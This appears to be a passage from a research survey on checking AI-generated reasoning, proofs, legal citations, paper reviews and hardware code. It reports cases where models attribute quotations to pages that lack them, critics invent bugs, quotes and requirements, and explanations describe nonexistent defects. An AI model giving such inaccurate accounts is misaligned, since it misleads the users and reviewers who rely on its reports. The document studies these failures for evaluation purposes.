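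Probably none of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof, though this is also unclear. A Lean proof of the main theorem would have shown that the result was true, and OpenAI could have corrected the text instead of withdrawing the paper, unless the formal statement didn't match the one in the paper.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to the 14 revised papers. Any of them could have had a valid Lean proof all along, because the formalizing model could have repaired an error without changing the manuscript. If a revision corrected the theorem, someone would also have to check which version of the statement the Lean proof establishes.

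Infobae's second report still gives three withdrawals, which leaves 719 manuscripts in the collection. Together, the withdrawals and first revisions affect 17 of the original 722, or 2.4%. This figure includes only the problems people have found so far, so it is a poor estimate of how many exist. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to emerge. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors that may be serious.

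### One sceptical verdict

Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the collection. The model described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination", she writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

How far this verdict can be trusted depends on how often the model rejects sound proofs. If GPT-5.6 Sol does only as well on research papers as the older GPT-5.5-xhigh did on VerifierBench, and one manuscript in ten is wrong, only about 28% of its rejections will be correct, and about 4% of the papers it accepts will be wrong.

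Even those figures hold only if the model judged the proof itself. It could have reached the same conclusion from the title alone, because most claimed breakthroughs on famous problems turn out to be wrong. A specific objection to a named step would be more useful, because an expert could check it.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best-studied mismatch between a proof's text and its Lean version comes from an earlier OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours writing the result in Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes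 Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

The written proof is 166 pages long. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed it was technically correct but found it very hard to learn from. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the proof with the Lean code and described two differences.

The first is Lemma 8.6, which concerns the equation Nφ = F, where F is a known function on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined), φ is the unknown function, and N measures the rate of change in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the size of φ's derivatives using the size of F's derivatives. To control m derivatives of φ, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean version uses m + 5. The Lean version is therefore weaker, because it requires a bound on one more derivative of F.

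The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k, and the paper's argument tracks the size of each wave's contribution.

- Bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F limit a wave's size to about |k|^−(m+4).
- Solving for φ can multiply that by about |k|.
- Taking m derivatives of φ multiplies it by about |k|^m.

The product is about |k|^−3. In two dimensions, the sum of these terms over all frequencies is finite, as the argument requires. The Lean proof uses the fifth extra derivative to get |k|^−4, which also has a finite sum. So the paper's stronger estimate appears to be sound, and the Lean proof uses one more derivative than it needs. But anyone using the four-derivative version elsewhere couldn't cite the Lean proof for it.

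The second mismatch is larger. Inequality 10.19 helps prove that two solutions with certain properties must be identical. It bounds an effect of pressure at a large distance R. The paper's bound uses a single measure of how far apart the two velocities are, while the Lean bound also uses a second measure, based on how quickly that difference changes from place to place. The two proofs split the integral differently and apply different inequalities, and the paper relies on a published theorem that the Lean proof does not use. This part of the paper could therefore contain an error even though the Lean proof is valid.

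GPT-6 Astra had pointed out both mismatches, in about three minutes each, after the researchers told it they suspected the translation was unfaithful. Such a prompt makes false alarms more likely, so the evidence for the mismatches is the researchers' own line-by-line comparison, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. They also predict substantial mismatches in OpenAI's related proof about the Euler equations, based on a preliminary look.

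### What the mismatch means for the result

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

Two different inequalities don't establish that the proofs differ in overall strategy, since they could share a main construction and differ only in how they estimate its parts. Either way, the Lean proof supports the theorem, provided the formal statement is faithful. It doesn't certify all 166 pages of the paper, whose own argument still needs ordinary refereeing.

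A natural remedy is to translate the Lean proof back into prose. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would then have to check the new text against both the Lean proof and the original paper. That objection applies if the goal is to certify the original. If readers only need a correct proof in ordinary language, a new paper written from the Lean code could replace the old one, and they would only have to check that it matches the code.

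Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. By their analysis, the general task is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program will ever stop and which no computer can solve for all programs. This rules out a translator that is guaranteed to work on every text. It doesn't establish how often translation fails on actual papers, and people can still check the translation of a particular paper.

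Better record-keeping could make that check easier. *Unit* (2026), which presents a type checker for formal proofs, proposes giving each definition and lemma in the text a counterpart in the formal proof. Where the text uses Lemma L, the formal proof should apply L at the corresponding point, and a program can check that the names match. This would catch a skipped lemma, but not a lemma with the right name and a weaker statement, such as the five-derivative version of Lemma 8.6. The paper therefore presents the matching as evidence for a reader to inspect, not as a conclusive test of whether the translation is faithful.

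### Checking ordinary chains with a solver

Programs can formally check some reasoning outside mathematics. A language model first translates each step into a logical formula. A solver, which searches for a way to make a set of formulas true together, then tests whether the step follows from what came before.

The solver first looks for a situation in which the premises and earlier steps are all true but the new step is false, and then for one in which the new step is true as well.

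| Can P be true and S false? | Can P and S both be true? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | S follows from P |
| Yes | No | S contradicts P |
| Yes | Yes | S is unsupported |
| No | No | P contradicts itself |

The second and third rows separate wrong steps from unsupported ones, which a single score from a process reward model can't do. The last row guards against contradictory premises. Any statement follows from them, so a system that ran only the first test would accept every later step once a contradiction had entered the chain.

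In the first section's example, a chain of reasoning says that Albert Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, then gives the year of his death as 1965. A model might translate the connection as "year of death = year of birth + age". The solver would then calculate 1955 and correctly report a contradiction.

But the translated rule is false in general. Someone born in December 1879 who died in April 1956 would also have been 76. A more careful translation allows either 1955 or 1956. The solver would still reject 1965, but it would also mark the correct year, 1955, as unsupported, because the premises don't establish whether Einstein had reached his birthday in the year he died. Most readers would accept that step, so the more accurate translation produces an apparent false alarm.

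Everyday reasoning relies on many unstated premises. VeriCoT, a system that Feng, Weir and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to supply them. It translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about all or some objects of a kind. It then looks for premises that would support the step in the source text, earlier steps and common knowledge. A solver checks the logic, and a person or another model can judge the premises, which remain available in ordinary language.

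That judgment is necessary because an added premise can make an invalid inference valid. Suppose a chain states that whales are mammals and concludes that they don't lay eggs. The conclusion doesn't follow until the system adds a premise such as "no mammal lays eggs". The solver would then accept the step, although the premise is false, since platypuses lay eggs. Comparing the conclusion with an answer key wouldn't expose the problem either, because the conclusion is true.

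Translation errors also accumulate over a chain. If a model translates each step correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will translate a whole ten-step chain correctly only about 60% of the time. Some mistakes will make sound steps fail, and others will turn a faulty step into a valid one, as happened with the polynomial. A person can catch both kinds by comparing the formulas with the original text, but has to check every formula, including those for steps that pass.

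## Steps that rest on outside sources, in REVEAL and legal citations

A solver can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. In mathematics, most premises come from the problem itself. Reasoning about history or law also relies on outside facts, so a step can fail because the fact it states lacks support or because its conclusion does not follow from the facts.

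Suppose a model has to say whether Charles Darwin read Gregor Mendel's paper on pea plants, and it writes:

1. Mendel published his paper in 1866.
2. Darwin died in 1882.
3. So Darwin read Mendel's paper.

A checker tests steps 1 and 2 by comparing their dates with a source, such as an encyclopedia article, and both match. To test step 3, the checker assumes the first two steps are true and looks for a way the third could still be false. Darwin might have lived another 16 years without ever opening the paper, so the inference fails even though both facts have support.

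If step 2 were instead "Darwin died in 1862" and step 3 were "So Darwin never read the published paper", the inference would be valid, but the source would contradict step 2. A checker that ran only one of the two tests would accept one of these faulty chains.

### Three labels for each step

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a dataset that tests checkers on both kinds of failure. Annotators considered up to three questions about each step.

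- **Relevance.** Does the step help to answer the question? An irrelevant step doesn't count against the chain.
- **Support.** If the step states a fact, does a given Wikipedia paragraph fully support it, partly support it, contradict it, or do none of these?
- **Logic.** If the step draws an inference, does it follow from the earlier steps?

Some steps both state a fact and draw an inference. Annotators judged the two separately, assuming the fact was true when they checked the inference and that the inference was valid when they checked the fact. A step that comes after a failed inference gets no logic label.

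The main part of REVEAL has 704 questions, 1,002 answers and 3,360 steps. Three models that are now old wrote the answers. The questions cover general knowledge and sport, and some require estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week.

Five annotators labelled each answer, and they often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.49 for support and 0.46 for logic. The researchers moved 224 answers, 18% of the total, to a separate set because each had a step for which no three annotators chose the same label. As with ProcessBench, scores on the main set therefore reflect the clearer cases.

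Only 200 of the 1,002 answers were correct in every step. Annotators judged 85% of the inferences valid, but they found full support for only about 44% of the factual steps. The second figure partly depends on the search for evidence. Annotators saw at most three paragraphs per step, so a true statement could look unsupported if the search missed the right paragraph.

The checkers in the original tests included GPT-3, Google's PaLM 2 and classifiers trained to judge whether one text supports another. Jacovi and colleagues report that these checkers were particularly weak at judging logic and detecting contradictions. Contradictions may be hard to detect because the two texts can be nearly identical, as with "Darwin died in 1862" and "Darwin died in 1882". Those checkers are obsolete, but much newer models also mistake a text on the right topic for one that supports the claim.

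### Real cases cited for the wrong point

In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. A database lookup can catch that mistake, but not a citation to a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of an actual court filing that cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but attributes to it a quotation that doesn't appear in the opinion.

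Verma tested 14 model configurations on American case citations from two collections. CLERC supplied about 2,000 citations from court opinions, and BriefMe about 750 from lawyers' briefs. He kept only citations that directly support a legal claim, then created errors at three levels of difficulty.

- **Easy.** Replace the cited case with one from an unrelated document.
- **Medium.** Replace it with another case cited in the same document. Only CLERC had enough surrounding text for this.
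- **Hard.** Keep the case and change only the page number.

The model received the passage and the text of the cited page, and had to decide whether the page supported the claim. It didn't have to search for anything. The table gives percentages for five of the configurations.

| Model | CLERC, easy | CLERC, medium | CLERC, hard | CLERC, false alarms | BriefMe, hard | BriefMe, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
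| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.8 | 90.3 | 59.8 | 13.1 | 82.0 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no extended reasoning | 99.6 | 90.2 | 48.5 | 15.6 | 64.0 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 88.5 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 82.7 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 91.6 | 60.6 | 34.9 | 79.6 | 50.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 54.0 | 5.4 |

Extended reasoning helped GPT-5.4 catch more wrong pages without raising more false alarms, but it still missed 40% of them in court opinions. Verma suggests, but didn't test, that briefs were easier because they make narrower claims, so a wrong page stands out more.

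One missed error involved a court opinion that cites page 364 of a decision about Donald Trump's casinos for the rule that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page number to 371, where the decision describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrongly claimed that page 371 explicitly contains a similar statement.

In roughly two-thirds of the misses Verma examined, GPT-5 attributed a claim to the page that the page didn't contain. Most of the hard examples contain a direct quotation, and in 92% of GPT-5's misses on those examples, the quoted words were not on the page. An ordinary text search would have flagged these quotations, but it would also flag some legitimate ones that the writer had shortened or adapted.

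Some of the altered citations may still support the claim by chance. Three legal analysts checked 23 citations from each collection, and on average they agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time for CLERC and 84% for BriefMe. If 12% of the wrong pages in CLERC did support the claim, and GPT-5.4 had accepted all of them, its true detection rate would be about 68% instead of 59.8%.

Verma doesn't claim that his errors match the ones lawyers or language models really make. A real mistake might involve two closely connected cases, one of which criticises the other. His preliminary tests suggest that such errors are even harder for models to detect than a wrong page.

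### Why a stricter instruction raises both rates

Verma then gave the models a stricter instruction to check that any quoted words appear on the page, and that the page supports the specific claim rather than just covering the same topic. For GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, detection of wrong pages rose from 59.8% to 73.2% on CLERC, while false alarms rose from 13.1% to 19.5%. On BriefMe, detection rose from 82.0% to 89.0% and false alarms from 14.4% to 21.1%.

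Both rates rise because the model has no information about which citations Verma altered, so it requires a closer match from every page. It catches more wrong pages, but it also rejects some sound citations that rest on a paraphrase or an analogy. Verma concludes that the instruction makes models more sceptical overall without making them better at telling altered citations from sound ones.

A rough calculation can separate these two effects. Suppose a model gives each citation a suspicion score and rejects everything above a cutoff, and the scores of sound and altered citations form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The original detection and false-alarm rates then determine the distance between the curves. From that distance and the new false-alarm rate, we can calculate what the detection rate would have been if only the cutoff had moved.

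| Model (CLERC, wrong pages) | Detection before (%) | Detection after (%) | False alarms before and after (%) | Detection expected from a stricter cutoff alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 59.8 | 73.2 | 13.1, 19.5 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 | 51.5 | 4.1, 5.1 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2 | 77.9 | 11.9, 36.4 | 86 |

On these assumptions, most of GPT-5.4's gain came from greater strictness, as Verma's conclusion would suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 improved much more than a stricter cutoff would explain, so the instruction probably made it better at telling good citations from bad ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse at this.

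Whether the extra false alarms matter depends on how much checking they cause. Suppose a brief has 40 page citations, and two give the wrong page. If GPT-5.4 performed as it did on BriefMe, it would catch 1.6 of the two errors on average and flag 5.5 correct citations. With the stricter instruction, it would catch 1.8 and flag 8.0. A lawyer would then have about ten citations to look up instead of seven, which is still far fewer than 40.

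### Planted errors in research papers

A research paper contains much of the evidence for its own claims. If the authors claim in the introduction that their method works in many fields, a reviewer can check in the results how many they tried. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) presents an agent of the same name that checks claims in this way. It reads a paper section by section and logs the paper's claims, marking each as supported, weak, invalid or not yet verified. The log also holds open questions and notes, and every criticism in the final review must cite entries from it.

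The researchers tested ProReviewer on 115 papers from an earlier dataset, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. Using a model with 8 billion parameters, it mentioned the planted error in 27% of them. The next best system, AI-Scientist-v2, did so in 21%, using a model about 50 times as large. ProReviewer's lead was largest on altered findings (24% to 9%), and the two systems tied at 27% on altered conclusions. The overall gap is only about seven papers, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that every system missed most of the errors.

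This test does not measure false alarms. It checks only whether the review mentions the planted error, so a system that lists more weaknesses has more chances to succeed.

Many of the misses involved inconsistent numbers or confusion of cause and effect. In other cases, the agent had recorded the error in its log but left it out of the review. A more thorough search wouldn't help there, but a person who read the log could still find the error.

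Two people also used the log to check ProReviewer's own reasoning in 120 criticisms from its reviews of 30 papers. The cited log entries supported 98.3% of the criticisms, but only 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper, so the errors were more often in the recorded facts than in the inferences drawn from them. Some entries gave a number from the wrong row or column of a table, and others recorded a result correctly but added an explanation that wasn't in the paper.

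### Objections missing from the labels

Researchers know about the errors they plant in a paper, but the paper may have many other weaknesses. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that looks for limitations the authors haven't acknowledged. Five critic agents, each specialising in an area such as methodology or fairness, raise objections and quote the paper as evidence. Another agent answers each objection on the authors' behalf, the critic revises or withdraws the objection, and a moderator rules on what is left. Finally, a "panel" consisting of a single model call reviews the results and corrects their categories and severity.

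The benchmark lists 1,905 limitations of 414 papers. About half come from peer reviews and half from later papers that cite the work. In a test on 100 of the papers, 40.3% of the system's objections matched a listed limitation, compared with 22.5% for the best simpler method. On average, the system's ten highest-ranked objections covered 36.1% of a paper's listed limitations.

About 60% of the objections therefore look like false alarms, but the researchers treat their scores as lower bounds because the list is incomplete, as it was for the mathematics papers with author-disclosed errors. They also had two people and two language models rate the validity of a sample of the objections from 1 (invalid) through 3 (partially valid) to 5 (strongly valid). The average was 4.3. If the sample had the same mix of matched and unmatched objections as the full set, the unmatched ones averaged at least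 about 3.8, even if every matched one scored 5. By these ratings, many of the apparent false alarms were reasonable objections missing from the labels.

The raters may not have been strict enough. The two human raters were a doctoral student and an undergraduate, who may not have known each paper's field well. One of the model raters, Claude Opus 4.7, comes from the same family as Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the objections. The system also read at most 12,000 characters of each paper, so some details it called missing may appear in the part it didn't read.

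The quotations need checking as well. The critics are instructed not to invent quotes, yet only 61.6% of the passages they quoted appear word for word in the paper. The researchers attribute the mismatches to critics combining evidence from several sections. Even if they are right, a reader who wants to verify such an objection has no exact passage to look up. The final panel offers little protection, since it rejected only 2 of 908 objections.

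A second problem with the labels makes the system look worse at finding limitations than it is. Of the listed limitations that every method missed, 42% required knowledge of later research, so even careful reading could not have revealed them.

### Showing people where a chain breaks

When so many flags are doubtful, a person has to decide which ones to believe. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues built ReasonDiag to help with that (*When the Chain Breaks*, 2026). It combines a search for evidence with a logical check and displays the results in four stages.

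1. A language model splits the chain into sentences, sets aside those with no checkable claim, and links the others to their premises, using the method of Mukherjee and colleagues.
2. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence for and against each claim. If the sources conflict or the search finds nothing, it flags the claim.
3. A solver tests a formal translation of each inference.
4. A diagram shows the flagged steps in red, with lines to the steps that depend on them. Clicking on a flagged step opens the evidence or the premises.

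For example, a chain might calculate the number of years from the Hubble Space Telescope's launch to 2025. If it gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990, the second stage should flag the date. The subtraction that follows is valid, but the diagram shows that it depends on that error.

Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag's error detection on 13 long chains with 1,171 checkable sentences labelled by people. ReasonDiag found 80.1% of the faulty sentences on average, but its precision was only 30.6%. GPT-5, asked a yes-or-no question about each sentence, found 65.8% with a precision of 43.2%, which gave it a higher ordinary F1 score (0.47 against 0.39). With a second prompt, adapted from one that judges whole sections, GPT-5 found only 4.1% of the errors.

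Some of the false alarms come from design choices. The solver rejects a step if it relies on any unstated assumption, and the second stage treats missing evidence as an error. These mistakes then spread through the links between steps, as they did for Mukherjee and colleagues. Chen and colleagues trace about 44% of the false alarms to this spread. In two of the chains, ReasonDiag caught every error, but more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong.

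Chen and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that a missed error leaves the user to search the whole chain, while a false alarm only adds one more sentence to check. The diagram also lets a user trace a cluster of red steps back to the one that started it. Their argument holds only for users who check the red steps, since anyone who just believed the marks would be wrong about two times in three.

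Sixteen people from a university tried the system on two chains each. A mathematics student started from the final answer of a 97-step chain and followed the red links back to a subtraction. The model had written that it would borrow one from the thousands but hadn't reduced the thousands digit. Another participant studied a chain about baseball statistics in which the model recalled some figures with the words "but I'm not sure". In later steps, the model treated those figures as established without having found new evidence. A logical check alone would pass the later steps because they follow from the earlier one.

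On a seven-point scale, participants gave the system an average of 6.25 for locating faulty steps and 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread. Some complained that crossing lines made dense chains unreadable, and one said that finding the root cause still took a fair amount of reasoning. The ratings show that participants liked the system, but the study had no comparison group that read the plain text, so it can't show whether the system helped people find more errors.

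Users also can't check reasoning that a provider withholds. According to Chen and colleagues, as of March 2026 OpenAI and Google provided only summaries of their models' reasoning, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral provided the full text. ReasonDiag can work on a detailed summary, but it will miss any error that the summary leaves out.

Several participants wanted the tool to correct errors as well as mark them, and to distinguish missing evidence from contradicting evidence. REVEAL already labels these two cases separately. With such labels, a user would know whether to look for a better source or to distrust the step.

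## Reviewers that reject correct work, in hardware code and revised answers

ReasonDiag's users had to decide which flags to believe by reading evidence that was sometimes unclear. Code allows a more direct check. If a reviewer claims that a program fails on a certain input, anyone can run the program on that input. Researchers can also use tests to identify correct programs, then count how often a reviewer rejects them for defects that don't exist.

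### CriticGPT

In June 2024, OpenAI announced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was trained.

1. Contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They were asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries.
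2. The same contractors rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had found it.
3. A second model learned to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that this model scored highly.

One of their test tasks is to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder /safedir. ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that this isn't secure, because a path such as /safedir_private/notes.txt starts the same way but leads to a different folder. Running the function on that path would confirm the bug. In the same critique, CriticGPT objected that the function opens files only for reading, although the task doesn't mention writing to them.

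For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote their own critiques. They could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs, and raters preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time. On natural errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. These errors were easier than the planted ones because a person had already caught each one, while contractors had designed the planted bugs to get past a critic.

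Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest score, which was its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it commented on. Suppose a critique with two comments has a predicted rating of 3.0 and one with five comments has a predicted rating of 2.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the shorter critique scores higher, at 3.2 to 2.9, but with a bonus of 0.3 the longer one does, at 3.9 to 3.6.

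Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and occasionally added their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than the ones people wrote alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. Raters preferred them to unassisted critiques 60% of the time. But OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented bugs.

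People may prefer a critique that doesn't improve their judgment. McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques improve judgment, using pairs of solutions to hard programming problems. In each pair, one solution passed the problem's tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution without running either. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't significantly help them.

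OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT wasn't suitable for deployment in practice. They accept that the new reviewer will miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want it to report only findings for which this quantity is high:

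P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a report takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The report is worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being correct. For a minor bug that would take only 10 minutes to fix later, the chance must be at least 75%.

Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Some of those changes may have been unnecessary, so this figure is only a rough guide to how many comments were right.

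### Correct hardware designs

Yasir Mahmud of the University of Florida built *RTLReviewBench*, a more controlled test of false alarms, from 114 pairs of correct and faulty code in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Both versions in a pair were written to the same specification, and a simulation confirmed that only the correct one passes the tests. In 97 pairs, the faulty version is a language model's failed attempt, and in the other 17, engineers inserted the fault. Each reviewer saw one version at a time and had to judge it without running it.

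The table gives percentages for seven of the twelve models. The third column counts a detection only if the reviewer's explanation identified the real defect.

| Reviewer | Faulty designs flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Correct designs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1 | 99.1 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 97.4 | 13.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 93.9 | 14.9 |
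| GPT-5.4 | 96.5 | 92.1 | 28.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 90.4 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7 | 41.2 | 41.2 |

Together, the twelve models rejected correct designs 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times. Llama accounts for 30 of the 59. The weaker proof checkers in Hard2Verify made the opposite mistake and accepted almost everything. The hardware reviewers were instructed not to assume that code works just because its syntax is valid, which may explain part of the difference.

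Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.4 caught the same share of faulty designs, but GPT-5.4 also flagged a larger share of correct ones. If one design in ten were faulty, about 86% of Claude's flags would be correct, compared with 27% of GPT-5.4's.

Mahmud found three common reasons why reviewers rejected correct designs. Some objected to valid features of newer versions of Verilog. Some invented requirements that weren't in the specification, for example about how a circuit should reset. Others misunderstood Verilog's rules.

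In one design, the code shifts a 4-bit number left and stores the result in 8 bits. Shifting 1100 left by two places gives 110000, which needs six bits. Verilog uses the width of the destination for this calculation, so nothing is lost. Gemini 3.8 Flash's review incorrectly described the shift as keeping only four bits and losing the leading 1s.

### Explaining before deciding

The standard instructions asked for a verdict followed by a short explanation, so the verdict couldn't draw on any analysis in the explanation. In 15 responses, the explanation ended by contradicting the verdict. For example, Gemma 4 called a circuit correct, worked through its logic, and then concluded that it was faulty.

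Mahmud put the reason first and told the reviewer to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step. GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, while its detection rate fell from 98.2% to 91.2%. If the model had only become more lenient, the bell-curve calculation from the previous section would predict a detection rate of about 85%. The actual rate was higher, so the model probably also became better at telling correct designs from faulty ones.

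Mahmud tested each change separately on the three models that had gained the most. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by about 8 points on average. Telling the model to trace the circuit after giving its verdict lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Both changes together raised it by about 13 points. Accuracy changed little for models that already reasoned at length before answering.

Taking a majority vote of five answers from the same model didn't help. The three models tested this way gave the same verdict all five times on 93–94% of the designs, so they repeated most of their mistakes.

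### Real faults, invented explanations

As with VerifierBench's proofs, a verdict may be correct but the reason given for it false. Mahmud had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 examine the explanations for all 1,309 correct detections. The two models could see both versions of the design and the output of the failed simulation. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled their disagreements.

The judges found that 1,234 of the explanations, or 94%, identified the real defect. Another 50 described a defect that didn't exist, and 23 were too vague to identify one. The judges disagreed about the last two even after the tiebreak. A person checked the 50 explanations labelled false and agreed with 48 of the labels. Both judges favored models from their own family by up to 9 percentage points, which could slightly inflate those models' results.

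Llama 3.3 70B did much worse than the rest. It flagged 84 of the 114 faulty designs (74%) but correctly explained the fault in only 47, which is 56% of the designs it flagged and 41% of all the faulty ones.

False explanations can mislead anyone who tries to repair the code. One faulty design reset as soon as a signal arrived, although the specification required it to wait for the next clock tick. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the design, but their explanations cited a legal way of setting an output as the error and never mentioned the reset. A programmer who followed them would have rewritten a working line and left the bug in place.

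### When a model acts on the criticism

A false alarm wastes some of a developer's time, but it may also lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured how often this happens. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution without seeing the correct answer. If the reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini received the criticism and revised its work once.

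Every reviewer saw the same 100 solutions, of which 52 had the right answer.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Fixed | Broken | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

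When Gemini reviewed its own work, it caught more errors than gpt-oss-20b did, but the revisions fixed fewer of them. The 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 6-point gain from self-review could be, and so could the difference between the two reviewers' final results.

Counting only the correct answers that became wrong understates the risk of self-review. Gemini rejected 18 of its own correct answers, but it kept the same answer in 15 of those cases and changed to a wrong one in the other three. If it had given wrong answers in all 18 cases, its final accuracy would have been 43%, lower than with no review.

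One of the three broken answers came from a geometry problem about counting circles. Gemini's solution found 17 groups of three points that didn't lie on a line. Each such group determines one circle, and Gemini assumed that no two groups gave the same circle, so it correctly answered 17. As reviewer, Gemini objected that some of the circles must coincide. It cited the nine-point circle, which passes through nine special points of any triangle, but this didn't justify a smaller count. Because of this objection, Gemini changed its answer to 7.

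Tanveer distinguishes *targeting* (which answers a reviewer rejects) from *repair skill* (how often a changed answer is right). The two reviewers clearly differed in targeting. Self-review rejected 17 correct answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted, while gpt-oss-20b rejected no correct answers that self-review accepted.

The experiment leaves open whether better reviewers also lead to better repairs, despite the paper's title. When Gemini changed its answer, the new one was right in 9 of 35 cases after self-review and 12 of 24 after criticism from gpt-oss-20b, but a gap that large could arise by chance about one time in ten.

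The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the criticism. Gemini might have fixed some of its mistakes if Tanveer had simply asked it to try again. With gpt-oss-20b as reviewer, the process used about five times as many tokens per problem as a single solution, enough for several fresh attempts and a majority vote. The three reviewers come from different model families, so the experiment can't separate a reviewer's ability from the advantage of using a different model.

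Most changed answers were wrong in other experiments too. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) studied models that revised their answers after checking their own work or reading other models' answers. Across 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method, 53–94% of the changed answers were wrong. But fewer than 2% of the changes replaced a right answer, so nearly all the wrong revisions replaced answers that were already wrong, which wastes computation but doesn't lower accuracy.

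Those figures don't explain all of their results. In one group debate, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B fell from 42% to 33%, but the counted changes from right answers to wrong ones explain at most about one point of that drop. The program that counted changes left out answers it couldn't parse, and these may account for the rest.

### Answers fixed minus answers broken

As with the restarts that Tyen and colleagues tested, the effect of review depends on how accurate the solver already is. If a share *a* of its first answers are right, then:

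net gain = (1 − a) × D × r − a × F × b

Here D is the reviewer's detection rate and F is its false-alarm rate. The revision corrects a share r of the wrong answers that the reviewer rejects, and makes wrong a share b of the right answers that it rejects.

Suppose a reviewer has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, and that revision fixes 25% of the rejected wrong answers and breaks 20% of the rejected right ones. These rates are close to those for self-review in Tanveer's experiment. The table applies them to two solvers that each answer 1,000 questions.

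| | Solver right 60% of the time | Solver right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers | 400 | 50 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 320 | 40 |
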